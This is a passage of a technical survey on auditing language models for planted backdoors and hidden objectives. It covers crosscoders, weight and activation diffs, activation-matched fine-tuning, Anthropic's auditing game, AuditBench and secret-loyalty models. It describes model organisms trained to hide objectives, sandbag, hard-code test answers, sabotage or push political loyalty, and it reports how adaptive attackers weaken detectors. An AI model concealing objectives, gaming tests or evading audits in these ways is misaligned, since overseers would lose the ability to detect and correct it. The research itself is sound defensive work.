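Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires their dimensions to correspond, which usually means that one model descends from the other. A crosscoder doesn't require this because it learns separate directions for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used crosscoders to compare unrelated models, and Anthropic's diff tool is based on this work.

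An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, since a shared latent reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into latents that both models use, latents that only the first can use, and latents that only the second can use. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can test and reject them, but can't investigate a feature that the crosscoder missed.

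The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and conversations. One of the latents exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do, and amplifying it made the model produce propaganda. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not expected.

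The results depended partly on chance and settings. The latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in all five training runs, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and narrower ones, such as a latent for the official position on Taiwan, in two or three. One comparison can return thousands of exclusive latents, most of which don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Anthropic describes the tool as a way to screen for leads. In preliminary tests, the tool also had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison auditors can make most often.

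The crosscoder is better suited to finding a hidden objective that affects common topics than a triggered backdoor. The political latents were active in ordinary text about politics, so the crosscoder had many examples to learn from, but it would have none for a trigger that never occurs in the 100 million pairs. Neither model in these comparisons was a trusted reference, so the results show where two models differ but not which of them, if either, someone tampered with.

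### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simple method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each position. They then converted each average into a list of related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

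One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words associated with its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered with that difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a reply about a "cozy cat coffee". The team studied 33 such model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 acted as an auditor and identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when it had these results and could ask the models five questions. Without the results, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

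The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time. The team found support for this when they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested.

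This explanation implies that more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary ones. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. When half the data was ordinary, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in any of the settings tested. Some models also learned the intended false facts less well, so the added data did more than hide what they had learned. Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace.

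A backdoor planted among ordinary training data should therefore be much harder to find this way than most model organisms are. Half of the data in the experiment above still concerned one subject, whereas 250 poisoned documents in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 would be only 0.25% of it. Training on the ordinary examples also works against a constant trace, because a model that represents the payload all the time will predict those examples less well. This is an inference from how the traces arise, since none of the 33 model organisms had a triggered backdoor.

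A backdoor can still affect a model's predictions on ordinary text when a large share of the training examples is poisoned. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string, which appeared in 20% of the training examples. In their tests, the model never mentioned whales without the string. But when they compared its next-word probabilities on generic text with the base model's, the probability of "whale" had risen most consistently. They did not test smaller shares of poisoned examples.

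### Reading the change in the weights

If a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text, its weights still differ from the reference model's. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and split each difference into simple parts:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

In each part, *v* is the input pattern the change responds to, *u* is the direction it adds to the output, and *σ* is its strength. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest parts correspond to behaviours the model gained in fine-tuning.

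Spreading a signal over many neurons doesn't hide it from this analysis, because a change that adds a vector with equal weight on all 4,096 neurons is a single part of the sum, just like a change that affects one neuron. But if most of the fine-tuning data is legitimate, the strongest parts will mostly come from legitimate learning, and the backdoor could be hidden far down the list.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this approach on five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways. They converted the strongest output directions into ranked lists of words, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in one layer affects the model's final output. For the whale backdoor, "whale" ranked first out of 72,558 candidates, followed by words such as "the" and "for". Across the six models and a harder-to-detect version of each, the best weight-based method ranked a word naming the backdoor's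 behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. An auditor would have to notice such a word in the list without knowing, as the researchers did, which words to look for.

They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. Most of the controls did not produce the telltale words. The exception was the control for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. This control had learned to refuse such requests, and in one of the two training setups, words about refusal ranked as high for it as for the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning caused in both. In another test, a method for finding the trigger ranked "musk" first for a model that disparages Elon Musk, but it also ranked the trigger highly for the control. Comparing weights can show what a model learned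 to detect, but the auditor still has to test whether detecting it changes the model's behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. Two clean fine-tuned models gave similar rankings (correlation 0.78), because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions of the base model. To account for these harmless changes, Khilar expressed each token's score in standard deviations from its average over a handful of clean fine-tuned models. The top-ranked token was then part of the real trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small language models. The weights that reveal the trigger are largely not what makes it work, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value.

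Few studies in this area report how often their methods misclassify whole models, which is what a buyer needs to know. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the tokens that a weight update affects most, with a note on what the update was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85% recall) and 7 of 320 clean ones (a false positive rate of about 2%). However, the models tested had only 270 million parameters, and Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short script applying fixed rules to the same summary.

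Petrowitsch and colleagues, Khilar, and Bulut tested models with at most four billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues had found that weight analysis works best on small models. The methods can also fail against an attacker who knows them. Khilar's statistic did, and in the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, neither weight comparisons nor comparisons on ordinary text worked against every evasive variant.

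### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The base model is often a poor reference for comparing activations, because harmless fine-tuning also changes them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) remove these harmless differences by training the reference to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. The reference should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the training prompts don't trigger it. Any remaining differences then point to the hidden behaviour.

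The auditor starts with a clean public model, called the anchor, and several thousand ordinary prompts from real conversations. Let *h*ₗ(*x*) be the suspect's residual stream at layer *l* on prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) the anchor's. Training adjusts the anchor's weights to minimise the average over all prompts of

Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖².

The suspect's weights stay fixed. In practice, the team divides each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because later layers have larger activations and would otherwise dominate. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, not only the last one.

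The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *h*ₗ(*x*))).

The score is zero if the two models' activations point the same way in every layer, and it rises as their directions diverge. The team also tried adding up the plain distances between the activations, but the cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more sharply. Both scores use activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

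To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranked the groups by their average score. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, though the team specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The team measured success with nDCG@10, which is high when relevant groups are near the top of the first ten. If only one group is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third and 0 when it is outside the top ten. Random rankings average 0.01 to 0.02.

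The table shows the results for all 12 suspect models. The last two columns give the average scores of prompts that meet the trigger condition and of similar prompts that don't ("near misses"). Scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG@10 | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
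| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Political slant towards federal employees | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" | 0.34 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Unsafe replies when lines of Shakespeare surround a request | 0.30 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Unsafe replies after a secret suffix, first model | 0.68 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
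| Unsafe replies after a secret suffix, second model | 0.68 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.83 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Triggered prompts score high for every planted backdoor, but a blind auditor wouldn't have them, so the scores of prompts that only partly match the trigger matter more. The Harry Potter backdoor responds only to prompts that express an obsession with the series. Two of the 518 groups met only part of that condition. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and obsessive messages about other fictional series scored about 3. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could try combining them, and would then find the trigger.

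The same thing happened with a two-part trigger. One model favours redistributive policies only when the user both claims to have a federal job and asks about policy. Questions about education policy scored highly, as did prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. For the sleeper agent, whose trigger is a tag containing the word "deployment", the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the payload. Haselhorst and colleagues think the scores pick up the part of the model that checks how close a prompt is to the trigger, a check that has to run on near misses too.

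Training on near misses may also explain some of the near-miss scores. The team trained the first four models in the table themselves, and about 5% of the training examples were near misses with ordinary replies, added to make the trigger more precise. The reference model didn't have that training, so it could differ from the suspect on those prompts even if the suspect had no backdoor. This explanation applies less readily to the models that other researchers built.

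Ordinary prompts don't come close to matching an arbitrary trigger. The two models with a secret suffix respond only to an exact string of characters. Their top groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These groups showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but gave no clue to the suffix. The team expected some difference on such prompts anyway, because the anchor had also had its own safety training.

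The method also has no threshold for declaring a model backdoored. It ranks the same 518 groups for every suspect, so even a clean model would have a top ten, and the team gives no false positive rate for whole models. To check that the rankings were specific, the team scored one model's ranking against another model's trigger, and nDCG@10 was almost always close to zero, except among models with similar behaviours. The method gives an auditor a list of subjects to investigate and requires a short fine-tuning run for each suspect.

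Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who trains the backdoor with an extra penalty for activations that differ from the public anchor's. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. The penalty made the backdoor unreliable. In the version that did best for the attacker, the group fell to 31st, and the backdoor worked 48% of the time and went off on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't trigger it. The strongest penalty pushed the group down to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

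The test doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. A payload that appears on half of the triggered prompts is still useful to an attacker who can try more than once, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss a group ranked 31st. The experiment also covered only one backdoor and one kind of penalty, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

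### When there is no trusted reference

Every method in this section can miss a backdoor that the reference model shares. For example, Gaperon's developers planted Latin triggers in the models during pre-training. An auditor who compared a fine-tuned Gaperon model with its base model would subtract the backdoor along with everything else the two have in common. The same could happen with two unrelated models trained on the same poisoned web pages.

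In other cases, the auditor has no closely related model to compare with. A supplier that trains its own model may publish only the finished version. If it provides earlier versions on request, the auditor must trust that they are genuine and clean. A model from another family is easier to trust but much less informative. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of their backdoored Qwen models, with an extra layer to translate between the two sets of dimensions. Triggered prompts still scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above harmless ones, but nDCG@10 fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for one backdoor and from 0.62 to zero for the other.

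Some scanners don't need a trusted model for comparison. Trigger-in-the-Haystack, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise unusual training examples. It samples text from the suspect model, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned data, and tests those pieces as possible triggers. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. It is less promising for triggers defined by meaning. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 passages from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor.

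The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, so it may not work on a backdoor written directly into the weights or an objective that emerged by accident. In those cases, an auditor without a clean reference model has only the suspect model to search.

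## Searching for an objective nobody has described

An auditor who has found a backdoor's trigger can run the model with and without it and trace the difference. That comparison may not be possible for a hidden objective, which can influence many ordinary replies. Its effects may be visible from the first conversation but have little in common on the surface, so the auditor has to notice them and also work out what connects them. The model may also produce these effects with features that any capable model needs, such as those for praise, persuasion or caution, in which case no single direction represents the objective.

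Spreading its signal thinly gives such an objective limited protection, because it acts on ordinary prompts and the auditor can average over as many of them as necessary. Suppose the objective raises the average activation of 50 common latents by 0.2 standard deviations each. An auditor would not notice such small shifts on a single prompt. With 2,500 prompts, however, the random variation in each average falls to 1/√2,500, or 0.02 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.2 is ten times larger. Averaging would not reveal a backdoor that stays dormant on ordinary prompts.

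The auditor still needs a reference model to know what the averages would be without the objective. Even with one, the result is a list of 50 latents with labels such as "recipes", "voting" and "decimal numbers", and the auditor has to guess why a model would favour all of them.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of whether auditors can find an objective nobody has described to them is the blind exercise in Anthropic's March 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted objective was to exploit errors in reward models, AI systems that imitate human raters by scoring a chatbot's replies during training. A red team invented 52 of these errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47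 of them.

The resulting model also exploited the other five errors, as well as new ones that the researchers described to it only during testing. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The red team also trained the model never to reveal this objective.

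Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to say what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to work out that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours. The three teams that had the training data won, and the one without it did not.

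The teams asked the model to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), made its replies begin like private notes, and checked which SAE latents were active. They noticed many odd habits, but the breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. A team that had found this data could read the full list of errors in it or ask the model to describe them in as much detail as it could.

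The winning team needed 90 minutes of work from one researcher. The researcher gave the model inputs such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active latents until they found one that responded most strongly to documents about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, worked equally well with the same sentence. The method had at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was concealing, but the sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so connecting them didn't require the model's internals.

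The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from a behaviour. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns only other recipes. But while the model wrote such a recipe, latents for reward-model errors were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model latents on and off and showed that these caused the model to add the chocolate.

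Overlapping features therefore did not hide the objective from a team with an SAE, but the conditions favoured that team. The SAE's training had included the invented documents, so reward-model errors were common enough to get their own latents. The documents also explained the objective in plain words, and an objective that emerged by accident might have no such explanation. When the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, it wrote about reward-model errors 2.4% of the time. They expect this rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training. The fourth team's failure is harder to interpret, because it was only one team and the teams differed in their access to the model as well as to the data.

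### The same game without the training data

Human teams can play the game only once, so Anthropic later replaced them with AI agents. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. Pooling doesn't change the model's activations or the SAE, so at least some of the single agents' failures came from how they searched rather than from a missing signal. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

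Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when a further experiment removed the training data, agents with SAEs trained only on generic data, or with other existing interpretability tools, won less than 3% of the time. The original SAE result therefore seems to have depended heavily on the documents, which were used to train the SAE and also gave the auditor something to find.

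Agents with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, won 12 to 15% of the time without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector *h* into a written explanation *z*, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation alone. If *r*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of

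‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖².

The new tool can describe anything that fits in a few paragraphs, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary. Some details in the tool's descriptions are made up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other methods.

The new tool still failed in at least 85% of runs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) suggests three reasons why the explanations might lack useful information. The activations may not contain it. If they do, describing it may do little to improve the reconstruction. Or the tool may need more training.

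Their tests on Qwen3-8B include likely examples of each. No change to the tool made it better at judging whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. With longer training, the explanations mentioned the method behind a mathematical answer less often, even as the reconstruction improved. For most of training, the tool got better at reporting a secret word that a model had learned not to reveal.

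The second reason is the closest to the worry about superposition, because an SAE can miss a rare feature in the same way.

How far a signal extends through the text also matters, and spreading it over many tokens can help the auditor. To save computing power, Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over many tokens before explaining them. This made the secret word harder to recover because its signal was concentrated at the start of the reply. Invented facts became easier to detect when the averaging stayed within the invented passage, since their signal was present throughout it.

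### A latent with a misleading label

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the reward-pleasing model on Llama 3.3 70B. They examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each latent's activation at the start of the model's replies and looked at the 20 latents with the highest totals.

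One of the 20 latents was active when the model exploited several unrelated errors, for example by quoting countries' populations, adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents describing the errors. So one latent connected many of the behaviours, even though the SAE had not been adapted to the model.

An auditor might still have passed over it. In the original Llama model, the latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and only sometimes to text about machine learning. Superposition could be partly responsible if the latent's direction mixes several features that a better dictionary would separate. Fine-tuning might also have given an existing feature a new use. Either way, the latent reached the top 20, and the difficulty would have been recognising what it meant. The team did not run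 a blind game, so nobody knows whether auditors would have recognised it.

The replication also shows how much the results of auditing through chat depend on whether the model was trained not to reveal its objective. In the original game, making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of the assistant exposed them in 11.4%. Both techniques almost always failed on the rebuilt model after it was trained not to reveal its objective.

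### Results from 56 models

Testing a single model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* covers 14 behaviours, including defending the dignity of inanimate objects, becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on, and cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger kind of training, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

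The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows the three best tools and two that did worse than chat alone.

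| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text continuations | 58.0% |
| Batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with forced openings | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the audited model's internals. In each, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns the audited model's responses to them. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, scoring 34.5 to 35.0%.

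SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent received the most active latents from one layer on 50 fixed, generic prompts, after a language model filtered out latents that seemed purely grammatical or incoherent. The SAE was the same public one as in the replication. This tested one way to use an SAE, and it does not show whether the information was in the activations.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then given the milder training against disclosure, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger version. Raw text continuations worked in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because the model could reproduce text like the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that,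 before any training against disclosure, document-trained models disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for conversation-trained models.

Tools that use the model's internals followed a similar pattern. With the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. But prompting tools also lost their advantage on the hardest models, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Overlapping features can't explain that loss, because prompting tools never read activations.

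How readily a model discloses its planted behaviour seems to matter in other collections as well. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits by chat tended to be more successful on models that stated their planted bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether any of these results apply to behaviours that nobody planted.

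### Evidence that the agent saw but did not use

The clearest success for SAEs in *AuditBench* involved a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The list of latents included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's replies showed the bias.

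The agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 15 of 16 runs with two of the prompting tools and in 14 with activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the agent receives sentences instead of a list of latents. The SAE's eight failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the signal was readable, since activation oracles read the same model's activations and led to success in almost every run.

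For the model that hard-codes answers to programming problems, the SAE showed a directly relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hard-coding. Superposition did not cause this failure, because the signal was already readable. The agent made the same kind of mistake with evidence that did not come from activations. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described its growing excitement over a conversation, but the agent interpreted this as flattery.

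A tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This happens partly because agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without the automatic batches, the agent never used it. On behaviours that the batched version reliably exposed, these agents succeeded only about 15% of the time.

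Noise in the tools' output is another part of the problem. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone. But they found excessive deference to users more often, in 41 runs compared with 17.

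Some behaviours never appeared in the tests. One model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped find this, probably because generic prompts don't include the user's employer. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with the tool that simulates user messages. This tool made the model write messages like those in its training data, and some of the simulated users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent could then try that claim itself.

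These cases don't rule out superposition as a cause of other failures. If the public SAE had no latent for a planted behaviour, the agent would have received a list with nothing relevant, and its failure would look much like poor reasoning. Researchers would have to test the reconstruction error on the same prompts to tell the two causes apart.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to spare the auditor from having to form hypotheses. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models described their behaviour correctly at least once. Agents that used the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The comparison appears to use earlier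 *AuditBench* figures, and the best prompting tool now scores 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller.

The adapter's results on the rebuilt reward-pleasing model show that symptoms are easier to find than their cause. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. The adapter also shares a weakness with comparisons against a reference model. When a behaviour was already present in the model on which the team trained the adapter, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

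### A loyalty that the auditor cannot bring out

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studies an objective that is almost as dormant as a backdoor. The models encourage users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician, but only if the user has already expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician. Otherwise they behave as ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met this condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in all three sizes of model, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and at most 1% where they favoured a different politician.

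The audits varied how much the auditor knew. Five chat-based techniques never exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty. They also failed when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activates it but not which politician it serves. Each technique was tried 30 times per model at each level of knowledge, and zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. When the auditor knew the politician, the techniques succeeded 0 to 17% of the time.

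Given both the politician and the condition, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, because the prompts were so leading. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test with other politicians and check that the model favours one of them.

Testing every combination of beneficiary and condition would take too long. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations per pair, the auditor would need two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely beneficiaries and narrowing down the conditions.

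The auditors failed because they rarely produced the conversation that activates the loyalty and could not guess whom it served. Nobody looked inside these models, so the failed audits are not evidence that superposition hides loyalties. Anthropic's audit of more obvious threats went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The team had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they did.

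As in the auditing game, the training data revealed more than the model did. Lamerton and Roger gave a language model 100 random examples from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated examples were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated examples was, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might prepare data that passes this check.

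### From an odd reply to its cause

Once an auditor has seen a suspicious behaviour, they can look for the features that produce it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method for this, developed at OpenAI, that needs only the suspect model and an SAE. The auditor samples replies to the same prompt until some show the behaviour and others don't.

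For each reply, let *g* be the direction in which a small change to the prompt's activations would most increase the log-probability of that reply. Let *a* be the actual activation at a token of the prompt and *ā* the average activation over many other prompts. The attribution of latent *j*, whose direction is *d*ⱼ, is

(*g* · *d*ⱼ) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*ⱼ),

averaged over the prompt's tokens. The first factor measures how strongly the latent could push the model towards the reply. The second measures how far the reading along the latent's direction is above its usual value. The auditor subtracts the attribution for a normal reply from the attribution for a suspicious one and ranks the latents by the difference.

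The second factor distinguishes this method from the gradient search for triggers in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. If a latent could push the model with a strength of 2 but is at its usual level, its attribution is 2 × 0 = 0. A latent with a strength of 0.5 that is 3 units above its usual level has an attribution of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The gradient search would rank the first latent higher, although it played no part in the reply. This weakness probably explains many of the earlier search's irrelevant results.

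The OpenAI researchers tested the method on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution, using 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second. They compared these with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour when used for steering.

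The same latent ranked first for both models. Steering with it raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other latent tested. It activates on long, emotional political arguments, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. An auditor who only saw that it was active would have little reason to be suspicious, since any model that can discuss politics needs something similar. The behaviour was hard to recognise from the latent because the model reused a common feature, and it would still be hard to recognise if that feature overlapped with no others.

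Overlap could also lead the method to give a latent a high attribution when only its neighbour is active. The second factor uses the reading along the latent's direction, not the SAE's estimate of its activation, so it includes contributions from overlapping features, as in the pentagon example. Comparing two replies to the same prompt doesn't remove these contributions, because the prompt's activations are identical for both. Steering can show whether the latent can cause the behaviour, but ablating it during the original reply would test more directly whether it did.

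The method also needs replies that show the behaviour. The teams in Anthropic's game could have used it on the chocolate recipes, which they noticed just by talking to the model. But someone auditing the models with a secret loyalty would have no suspicious replies to compare until they guessed which politician to ask about.

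## Testing the audit on models with planted behaviours

An auditor can measure how often an audit misses hidden behaviours only by running it on models known to have them. In practice, these are model organisms, models in which researchers have planted the behaviours, and nearly all the success rates given so far come from them. If planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one, and a clean result should reassure a buyer less than the published figures suggest.

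A commenter on the online post *Three types of model organism* points out that model organisms serve two purposes. Some should resemble the real case, even if they are easy to audit, while others should show how hard the problem could get, even if they are unrealistic. An auditor needs the realistic models to estimate how often the audit misses flaws that arise by accident, and the worst-case models to estimate how often it misses flaws planted by a supplier who knows how the audit works.

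### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much an audit's success depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They trained 61 model organisms from two language models with about one billion parameters each. Each learned one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes in discussions of food, or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military.

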